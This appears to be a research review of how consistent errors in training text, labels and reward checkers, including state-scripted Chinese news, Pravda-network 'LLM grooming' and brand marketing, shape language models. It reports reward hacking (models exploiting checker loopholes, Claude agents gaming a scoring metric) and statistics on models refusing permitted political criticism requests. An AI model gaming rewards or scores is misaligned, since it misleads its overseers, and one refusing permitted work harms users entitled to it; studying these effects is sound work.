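Random errors and a false rule differ in several ways. To isolate predictability, Krestnikov ran another experiment with larger models, keeping the set of possible wrong answers the same and changing only how they were selected. In the predictable condition, the last digit of a chosen number in the problem determines the error. For example, if the digit is 4, the answer might always be 6 too high, and if it is 7, the answer might always be 2 too low. A model can learn this as a lookup table with ten entries.

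| Wrong answers in the text | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| Chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| No wrong answers | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The correct answer's share was about 55 to 57 percent when the model couldn't predict the error and 43 to 45 percent when it could. This difference barely changed as the models grew sevenfold, but it shrank when the error pattern was harder to learn. When the error depended on the sum of two or three digits, the share was about 49 percent for the 474-million-parameter model. When the error depended on all the numbers in the problem, the model never learned the pattern, and the share was 54.8 percent, almost the same as with random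 errors. Those errors were completely deterministic, so the share depended on whether the model could learn the rule behind them.

Despite the 43 percent share, the model with 474 million parameters gave more probability to the correct answer than to the predicted error, with the correct answer getting 65 percent of their combined total. Combining the averages suggests that the model gave very roughly 43 percent to the correct answer, 24 percent to the predicted error and the remaining third to other errors. A model that had fully learned the pattern and copied the frequencies would have split its probability evenly between the correct answer and the predicted error. The low share could mean that the model moved towards the false system, or that it was less confident in its arithmetic. Krestnikov can't tell which, because he saved only ratios of probabilities before deleting the models.

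The score for one false rule isn't directly comparable with the others, because it counts only the single answer that the rule produces, whereas the random and one-digit scores count about 17 possible errors. When compared with only the expected error, the correct answer did worst with the simplest pattern, scoring 50 percent when one rule determined the error and 65 percent when a digit did.

### When errors outnumber the truth

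When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the models usually favored whichever answer was more common in the training text. Krestnikov varied the proportions of correct and wrong solutions in the 3.5-million-parameter model's training text. When 60 percent of the solutions were wrong, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72 percent of comparisons. When 80 percent were wrong, it did so in 90 percent. Comparing the correct answer with a single false one is fair here because the rule allows only one wrong answer.

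Random errors were less damaging even when they were far more common. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on one correct solution per problem and one, two or four wrong ones. If the models had simply copied the frequencies in their training data, the correct answer's share would have been 50, 33.3 and 20 percent. Its actual share was 56.3, 44.9 and 36.1 percent. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, the remaining 64 percent was spread over about eight possible errors, or roughly 8 percent each, so the correct answer would often still be the most probable one.

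### The exception and the withdrawn claims

Models did favor the correct answer over one false rule. Krestnikov built a "ladder" of false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. With the simplest rule, the correct answer's share was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and higher in smaller models. That rule is consistent and easy to store, so it should have behaved like the other false rules. Krestnikov doesn't know which of its properties made the difference, so the general finding may not hold for false rules he didn't try.

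He designed the ladder to test the idea in his title. Training rewards a model for predicting text with limited capacity, so the model might favor a compact set of true rules over errors that take more memory to store. If so, the truth's advantage should grow with the complexity of the false system. Pairwise accuracy did rise by 16 points from the simplest rule to the most complex, but the full share fell slightly, from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. In a similar experiment, pairwise accuracy rose from about 47 percent with one false rule to 88 percent with ten competing ones, while the share fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent. Pairwise accuracy rose only because the complex errors were harder to predict.

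Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the errors. He also withdrew his first version's claims that the preference exists at every model size and that consistent errors push the score below chance. The below-chance scores were an effect of length.

The remaining results come mostly from artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than 3.08 billion parameters. He trained most of the billion-parameter versions only twice per condition. The network's design may also matter, since a 413-million-parameter model with an older architecture scored 51.2 percent against random errors, compared with 56.8 percent for a newer design of nearly the same size.

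A test on Wikipedia text gives some evidence that the finding holds outside mathematics. Krestnikov made the same substitutions of names and other details throughout half the paragraphs. The models favoured the original paragraph in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs, so they did not filter out this consistent falsehood either. He draws no conclusion from random substitutions, because they allow too many possible false paragraphs to count.

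### From digits to publishers

These experiments did not involve publishers, so applying the results to company brochures or government statistics requires an inference. If a publisher's identity predicts the direction of its error, the error is a learnable pattern, as it was when a digit predicted the direction. A model that reads many vendors' pages could learn that vendors' figures run high, and training to predict text would not discourage this. If every available page comes from a publisher with d = +1, their shared bias resembles a single false rule. Random mistakes by disinterested publishers resemble the scattered errors, which compete with one another as well as with the truth.

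The analogy is imperfect because real bias is less exact than a lookup table. Vendors inflate their figures by different amounts, and the figures also contain noise. Krestnikov's results with two and three digits suggest that a partly predictable error may be enough to remove the truth's advantage, but he did not test errors that combine a bias in one direction with noise.

Learning a publisher's pattern could also help a model. To predict both a vendor's 105 and a laboratory's 100, it has to represent how the two kinds of page differ. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a similar distinction can arise in a simple one-layer model. When true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, the model can predict the text better by separating true from false internally. A model might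 therefore learn to recognise unreliable sources, but it would still have to use that distinction when a user asks for a figure without naming a publisher. This is one reason researchers have tried source tags and studied further pretraining on state news.

Independent checks in the training text may help as well. Krestnikov added verification steps that connected the false rule to other kinds of problem. The correct solution then won 60.5 percent of pairs at 86 million parameters, compared with 51.4 percent without them. He measured only pairwise accuracy in this experiment, so the true effect may be smaller.

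### Supervisors who make consistent errors

The people or models that label examples can also introduce consistent errors during fine-tuning. If a rater always picks the answer that favors a sponsor's product, the model can learn that pattern.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes the classic experiments, which used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. A small model labelled examples, and a larger one, the student, trained on those labels. The researchers measured how far the student closed the gap between the small model's performance and the performance the student would have reached with correct labels. The largest students often closed more than half the gap on language tasks, but usually only about a tenth when they learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

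One experiment used a set of science questions to compare different kinds of error at the same error rate. When the supervisor's errors followed from features that the student could also use, the student copied them and hardly improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped the same number of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to labels that already contained learnable errors, the student recovered almost to the original supervisor's accuracy but did not exceed it, so training had removed most of what the error model calls noise and kept the bias.

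Students copied the supervisor completely when its opinion was easy to see. The researchers added a sentence to each question stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, and the average share of the gap that students recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A training method that rewards a student for confidently disagreeing with its labels had recovered about 0.8 on the original tasks, but only 0.046 with the added sentence.

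In one encouraging result, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. But the supervisors were small language models, whose mistakes may be hard for another model to imitate. The researchers warned that a very capable model could be much better at imitating human mistakes.

### What later work adds

Researchers have since proposed several reasons why a student doesn't absorb all of its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely the student fits the labels, and stopping training early. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple class of students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In their main case:

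student's error = error it would make with perfect labels + part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

All errors here are mean squared errors. The equation shows why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it harms the student. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student's error depends on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in a direction that the student can learn.

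Adding more supervisors doesn't correct a bias they share. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ but not the error they have in common, just as Jackman's polls could not reveal a shared lean before the election. A small set of correct labels can show which supervisors to trust more, but no weighted average of the supervisors' labels removes a bias they all share equally.

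*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers and data with systematic biases, such as those tied to demographic groups. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. That seems risky if the student has already learned the bias well enough to be confident in it. *SIMIT* (2026) argues that when a model learns from its own guesses, label errors unrelated to the input can leave the best solution unchanged, but errors that match the model's existing mistakes reinforce them.

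Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 project in which two people spent a week refining earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between two small Qwen models. Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, though Anthropic reports in a technical post that the agents gamed the scoring in unexpected ways. The 0.97 shows that a student can overcome the mistakes of a less capable teacher. Those mistakes served nobody's interest, so the result is little evidence of what happens when a teacher's labels consistently favour one side.

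### Faulty checkers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and a checker rewards the ones it accepts. Random mistakes by the checker weaken the reward signal without reversing it. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 20 percent of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 20 percent of correct ones. A correct answer then earns a reward 80 percent of the time and an incorrect one 20 percent, so correct answers keep a 60-percentage-point advantage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to trigger a systematic mistake but not a random one.

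In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums of decimal numbers. They trained the model OLMo3-7B with checkers that made different mistakes, then counted its correct answers on new problems. Before training, it got 16.2 percent right.

| Checker used in training | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 87.4% |
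| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the truth | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing the word "Certainly" | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing the word "python" | 2.0% |

Random mistakes did some damage, but much less than a loophole that the model could exploit. The word in the loophole mattered because of the behaviour that came with it. The model mostly added "Certainly" to reasoning that was still sound, but with "python" it learned to write what looked like computer code, followed by an arbitrary number. The main patterns were the same in a model with 32 billion parameters.

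In the experiment closest to directional bias, Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted answers near the truth and made it accept near misses on only one side, either too high or too low. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training because it accepted only half the range, but the model trained with it ended up worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. A buyer comparing the two checkers by initial error rate would have chosen the more harmful one.

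Using an accurate checker on one training step in ten was enough to repair most of the damage from the milder loopholes, while the "python" loophole required it on every second step. The model usually kept exploiting the loophole but learned to combine it with correct answers.

Egashira and colleagues inserted these mistakes deliberately, but real checkers may have several interacting flaws. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies existing mistakes in a set of programming tests that persist on particular tasks.

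### Training without the flawed labels

Another response is to avoid external labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. On a task where people were about 60 percent accurate, the method reached 80 percent, the same as training with correct labels. Prompting the model with people's less accurate labels did not bring out its full ability.

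Krestnikov's false rules were consistent and predictable too, so these criteria may not exclude a systematic falsehood. They also can't identify a concept that nothing leads the model to use. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another pattern stands out more than the truth. They gave a model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Changes of tense, which presumably stood out less, reduced most methods' accuracy by less than 2 points.

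Political slant caused a similar failure. Canavan and colleagues used public statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning, which were unrelated in the data. Even with prompts about accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and excluded methods that fine-tune the model, so newer systems may do better. The researchers could detect the failure only because they had the correct labels, which a developer would lack on the tasks where such methods are most useful.

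## State-scripted news in language model training data

Krestnikov invented the errors in his training text, but some publishers produce consistent, self-serving text on a national scale. The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, and benefits when they make the Party look good. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of whether such text gets into language models' training data and changes their answers. They accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six results. That argument is weaker if the studies share a flaw.

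The researchers began with two collections of articles, both of which they call "state-coordinated media". The first holds 530,694 articles published in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022, which earlier work had traced to central government scripts. The second holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political doctrine. The app is openly official, but newspaper readers may not know that an article follows a script.

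### Official wording in a web dataset

In the first study, the researchers searched for this wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset with about 189 million Chinese-language documents. The dataset comes from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many AI developers use. The researchers counted two documents as a match if enough of their five-word sequences overlapped. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

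About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate, but pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions matched at rates between 3 and 24 percent, depending on the keyword. The pages that teach a model about Chinese politics therefore contain much more official wording than the dataset as a whole.

Princeton SPIA (2026), the public affairs school where one of the study's researchers trained, reports that state-scripted news was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia entries. That comparison is uneven because it counts official wording on any website but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's wording the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

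Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would still keep almost nine in ten of the matching documents. Those documents also contain little evidence that the wording came from the state, so a model can't easily infer the interest direction.

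Most matching pages share only some passages with a state article. The researchers think more of the matches come from official stock phrases spreading across the Chinese internet than from direct copying. A page can contain such a phrase without making the government's case, so the 1.64 percent figure may overstate the amount of propaganda. But the two collections cover only part of what the state scripts or controls, and no search of a dataset can find the critical articles that censors kept off the web.

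### Completing official phrases

Commercial developers mostly keep their training data secret, so the second study tests their models indirectly. Models memorise some of the text that appears often in their training data. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of the state articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced something close to the real ending.

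Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, and did at least as well on these as on the general phrases. Guessing is unlikely to explain this result, even though official prose is formulaic, because the state phrases were harder to guess. In CulturaX, 44 percent of the general phrases had only one possible ending, compared with 6 percent of the state phrases.

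These results are good evidence that the models saw official wording in training. They don't show how much, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise. A model could also have learned a slogan from an unrelated website. The researchers therefore also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely printed scripts, and models could reproduce some of these. A model that can recite a slogan may not give more favourable answers about the government, so the next study looked at models' answers.

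### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one in which the researchers changed the training text themselves, and it carries most of the causal argument. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on Chinese text. They chose it because it had seen very little Chinese, and probably almost no state-coordinated media. Separate copies of the model received different text:

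| Training text | How the researchers chose it | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted news | Articles traced to government scripts | – |
| Unscripted news | State-controlled articles from the same set of newspapers, matched by broad topic, year and length | Subject, period and newspaper style |
| General web text | CulturaX pages with little or no official wording, matched by length | Exposure to Chinese text of any kind |

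Each copy received up to 64,000 examples, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They then trained each version briefly on English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's answer. If the extra Chinese text had no effect, GPT-4o would judge the new answer more favourable about half the time.

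After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new answer was more favourable almost 80 percent of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The result would be hard to interpret without the other two groups. Llama 2 had learned about China mostly from English text, so any Chinese text might have made it more favourable. General web text did, but by less than scripted news. Scripted news also had a larger effect than unscripted news, so something about the scripts themselves made a difference, beyond the newspapers' usual subjects and style. It could be the scripts' content or their repetitive phrasing, which would fit Krestnikov's finding that models readily learn consistent errors.

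However, the researchers matched articles only by broad category, such as local politics or business and finance. Within local politics, a scripted article praising Party leaders may be matched with an unscripted one about a drainage project. The unscripted articles also don't represent independent journalism well, because the state controls those newspapers too. The difference between scripted and unscripted news therefore excludes any influence the state has on both.

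A fourth group, trained on independent Chinese-language reporting, could have shown how a model answers when the state doesn't control the news it is trained on. Training on a mixture of independent and scripted news could have shown whether the independent reporting offsets the scripts, which would be useful to know because commercial models are presumably trained on both.

One question shows how large the change could be. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After 64,000 examples, the model trained on general web text still gave that answer. The model trained on unscripted news answered that China is not an autocracy and described a hybrid system, while the model trained on scripted news called China a democratic country, citing "people's democracy". This is only one question, and the 80 percent figure measures how often answers became more favourable,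 not by how much. When GPT-4o rated answers one at a time instead of in pairs, scripted news again had the largest effect.

### How far the result applies to commercial models

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is small by commercial standards. It had also been trained on little Chinese text, so its answers in Chinese may have been easier to change than those of a commercial model that handles Chinese well. But a commercial model's training data may include far more than 64,000 examples of official text.

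The last text a model is trained on also tends to influence it most, and in this experiment the state articles came after nearly everything else. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article for general readers in Good Authority, warns about this. Commercial developers mix their sources and then spend much more effort on fine-tuning, which can weaken the effect, as the researchers found when they translated the instruction examples into Chinese.

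Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, gave similar results. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Llama 2, although the second model is even smaller than the first. The experiment shows that scripted news can make a model more favourable to the government, but it can't show how much such news has done this to ChatGPT or Claude.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and Korean, which share some characters or word fragments with Chinese, and smaller but still present in English. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers should be more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English. The researchers could test this prediction even though they couldn't see the models' training data.

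### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, they put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that both versions of a pair appeared in one language and the judges couldn't tell which was which. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese judged GPT-3.5's answers, and language models judged a larger set of questions:

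| Model | Judge | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nine people | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The human result matters because most of the other evidence on answers, including the training experiment, relies on a language model to judge what counts as favourable. A bias in the judge could have skewed all of those studies in the same direction. For GPT-3.5, people and GPT-4o produced nearly the same figure, although they judged different sets of questions. Correcting the automated results with human labels also changed them little.

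For questions that weren't about China, the assistants preferred the Chinese-prompted answer 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance. In the automated tests, however, several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Chinese state media often defends the Russian and North Korean governments, so the result fits the researchers' explanation. National pride among Chinese speakers would not explain more favourable answers about North Korea.

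The fifth study used questions from real people, with 822 Chinese-language prompts mentioning Xi or the Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers found the language gap again. They estimate that about 1.7 percent of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics, and nearly half of those in their sample asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay. Users therefore encounter these answers, but the study didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

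### What a language gap can detect

Comparing languages is attractive as a detection method because it needs no access to the training data and no agreed true answer. But like a comparison of two pollsters, it measures only a difference:

gap = lean in Chinese − lean in English

The same gap appears if the Chinese answers are too favourable, if the English answers are too harsh, or if both are slightly off. A lean that is equal in both languages produces no gap. For example, *Cross-Model Audit*, a page on the researchers' companion website, describes the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as favourable to China in both languages, which leaves only a small gap between them. The researchers therefore also compared different models' answers in the same language. In the original paper, they found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of questions. As with Jackman's pollsters,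 a lean common to all the models would still go unnoticed.

The gap could also come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *Multi-part case study on China’s media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests in which the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, gave ten commercial models identical requests for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five protest flyers about Xi but wrote all five about President Trump. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia.

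A model that has learned to avoid giving offence in this way might also soften its answers in Chinese, regardless of the news in its training data. It might also infer from the language what the user wants to hear. These habits could come from the training text too, but a developer would need different remedies for them. Two of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the political requests. Testing whether such models still show a large gap between languages would help separate caution from the influence of state media.

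### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study tests the simpler objection that people write more kindly about their own country in their own language. If that were the whole explanation, the gap should be similar in Norway and Turkmenistan. The researchers picked 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers, so the local press probably supplies much of the political text in that language. They asked about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly rating by Reporters Without Borders.

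Local-language answers were more favourable than English ones mainly where the press was less free, a pattern that national pride alone can't explain. In the freest countries, the two Claude models showed almost no gap between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes less favourable in the local language.

The researchers also checked whether the pattern came from using English as the comparison language, since English-language writing may be unusually hostile to unfree countries. They replaced English with Spanish and with Chinese on a sample of the questions, and the pattern held in every case except Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. It mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country. It was also much weaker for questions about individual leaders, particularly in the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

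This is the broadest of the studies, but it can't establish cause. Countries with little press freedom differ from Norway in many other ways, including wealth and the amount of text online. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest press-freedom categories, and asking more questions about each country doesn't enlarge that sample. Those ten, which include both India and Turkmenistan, also control their media in very different ways.

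### Repeating the tests on newer models

Developers had retired most of the models used in the original tests by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated several of the tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across the 37 countries and China, the correlation between press freedom and favourable local-language answers was −0.89. The countries therefore fall near a straight line, with more favourable answers where the press is less free, but the correlation doesn't measure how large the differences between answers are.

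*Cross-National Audit*, which presents the new country results, also used a different method. It dropped every question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original study kept refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent, so the models' results cover different sets of questions. The judges were also different, and a panel of six language models judged most of the new tests.

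The newer models completed many more of both the official and the general phrases than the older ones. Larger models usually memorise more, but the procedure may account for part of the increase. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much. The scoring program looked for the right ending anywhere in the output, so longer answers had more chances to match. The repeated test shows that better models and two more years of safety work did not remove the pattern, but it is less useful for judging whether the pattern has grown.

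### A favourable answer and a false one

None of these studies measures factual error. The judges chose the answer that reflected more positively on a country, and that answer can also be the more accurate one. The studies have no true value to subtract, so nobody can calculate a signed error or β from them. Their questions also don't ask for figures, such as official growth rates, that could be checked against an outside measurement.

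Answers to another question, whether China's local elections are fair, show that tone doesn't always indicate accuracy. The model trained on scripted news generated praise for the government's commitment to open elections. The model trained on unscripted state-controlled news generated an answer that included unfair rules and the need for government approval to stand for election. The third model had the least exposure to state-coordinated media, because it was trained on general web text from which the researchers had removed pages with official wording. It generated the claim that China has a multi-party electoral system, which is misleading at best, since other parties can't compete with the Communist Party for power.

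Government text can also make answers more accurate. In a smaller test, Waight and colleagues asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, when children should receive particular vaccine doses. The models gave the American schedule between 65 and 78 percent of the time. Where the national schedule differed from the American one, a model was more likely to give the correct national answer if most of the language's speakers lived in that country.

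The researchers expect companies and interest groups to influence models in the same way if they publish enough consistent text. The vaccine test only partly supports this, because it also concerns governments, and vaccine schedules have fewer competing versions than most commercial claims do.

### The Pravda network

Chinese newspapers print scripted news for human readers, and the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence language models in the past. The Pravda network appears to be different. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a group that investigates online influence campaigns, describes it as a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that is almost certainly meant to shape chatbots' answers. Critics call this tactic "LLM grooming". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network's roughly 150 sites produce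 no original content and instead republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza (2025).

Estimates of the network's effect differ widely. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 percent of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2 percent and were inconclusive in 18.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Seven of the ten cited the network's articles as sources (The Daily Declaration, 2025).

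Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming. Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the difference. Axios reported that in an earlier audit of Russian disinformation, NewsGuard tested each false claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to produce disinformation. The overall repetition rate was 31.75 percent. Suppose a chatbot repeats a claim 5 percent of the time after a neutral question, 30 percent after a leading one and 60 percent after a malicious request.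 The average is about 32 percent, but someone who asks a neutral question faces a risk of only 5 percent. If NewsGuard used a similar mix for the Pravda claims, both estimates could be right.

NewsGuard's figure also depends on its choice of claims. It tested falsehoods that the network was already promoting, so the figure doesn't describe answers to ordinary questions about Russia or Ukraine. Some of those falsehoods may also have become easier to reject after fact-checkers covered them. One claim NewsGuard tested was that President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that a question about this claim produced no references to Pravda sites. When a writer for UTS tried it later, ChatGPT and Copilot both called it false and linked to fact-checks. The low estimate comes from 13 questions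 on four chatbots, which could easily miss the subjects on which the network is most successful.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they did find to data voids, subjects on which a search turns up few reliable pages. That doesn't rule out manipulation, because a void explains why a false page appears in the results but not why someone published it. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. To measure the network's own effect, researchers would need to compare subjects with equally thin coverage, including some the network had written about and some it had not.

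The audits also don't show whether the falsehoods came from training or from a web search. According to FDD (2026), an American think tank, a chatbot's clickable citations come from its search tool, so the cited Pravda articles are evidence that the chatbots found them by searching. State media has an advantage in search results even without a campaign aimed at AI, because it is free to read while many Western newspapers charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers.

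The evidence is thinner for training. DFRLab found the network's content in Common Crawl and reports further signs that models had learned from it. But Common Crawl is a raw archive, and developers usually filter it and remove duplicates before training. The network republishes other people's articles, so much of its material may be removed then, whereas China's official phrases survive inside millions of otherwise different pages. No one appears to have compared a model trained on Pravda articles with one trained on matched news from other sources. That experiment would show whether the network's text can change a model's answers without a search.

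## Marketing pages and the products that models recommend

Companies also publish large amounts of consistent, favourable text about themselves, and they gain when a chatbot recommends their products. A company's interest direction is +1 for a model's rating of the company's own product and −1 for the model's rating of a competitor's. A model may keep recommending a brand because it learned from the brand's marketing, or because the product is good or well known.

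*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) distinguishes three influences on which brands a model names: how often a brand appears in the pretraining text, the kinds of answers that later training rewards, and the pages that a web search retrieves.

These influences reflect sellers' interests to different degrees. Advertising makes a brand appear more often in text, but so do news reports, independent reviews and complaints. Later training mostly reflects what the developer and its raters consider a good answer. Retrieval gives sellers the most direct influence, because they can write the pages that the model reads.

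Żatuchin asked three AI systems 250 questions covering 50 brands in February 2026 and again in September. The brands ranked in almost the same order by share of recommendations (rank correlation 0.994), and their shares were associated with company size both times. Large companies advertise more, get more press and may sell better products, so this association doesn't show which of these factors influence the recommendations. Żatuchin draws no conclusion about causes.

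### The training stage at which brand preferences appear

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models about 42 product categories, from soda to cloud providers. The models had to name, choose or recommend a brand. In a longer exchange, they gave a recommendation and then said which brand they would pick.

| Request | Categories where the most common answer differs from the brand most often named | Answers that match the model's own answer to "name a brand" |
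|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick | 26 of 42 | 31% |

When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models usually named Nike, but when asked to recommend one, they picked Brooks. Similarly, they named Chrome but recommended Firefox, and named Google but recommended DuckDuckGo. The brands they named were market leaders, so if a brand's presence in text decided recommendations, the models should have recommended those brands too. This is some evidence against the idea that models recommend the company with the most publicity. It doesn't rule out an effect of marketing, because smaller brands advertise as well, and a model could have learned to associate Brooks with advice from runners' forums, magazines or Brooks itself.

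To find out when the preference forms, Parikh used three models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. After pretraining, these models imitated example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then learned from pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference optimization). Parikh showed every copy the same short lists of brands and measured how strongly it preferred the brand the 102 models had picked over the one they had named. A score of 50 percent would mean no preference.

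| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during preference optimization (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

The pretrained versions of the models already associated some brands with fame and others with recommendations. Tulu's pretrained version completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but completed a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10. Preference optimization then made the models more likely to name the brand they associated with recommendations.

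Brand examples can't easily explain that change. Parikh searched the 260,000 answer pairs used for OLMo 3 for recommendation requests in the relevant categories. The better answer named the picked brand first in three cases, and the worse answer in one. The same stage also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5 percent after pretraining and 67 percent after preference optimization.

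Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu, and preference optimization moved Tulu's picks towards the brands GPT-4o favours by 8 points (90 percent interval 2 to 14). A similar test on the two OLMo models found no clear movement towards the brands favoured by the model that wrote half of their preferred answers. If Parikh is right, a brand preference could spread from one developer's model to another's without any marketing text in the later stages of training.

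The timing is also less certain for OLMo 3 7B than its 24-point rise suggests. That figure comes from probabilities, and when Parikh had the model generate answers instead, its picks barely changed during preference optimization and shifted only during the reinforcement learning that followed. All three models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe.

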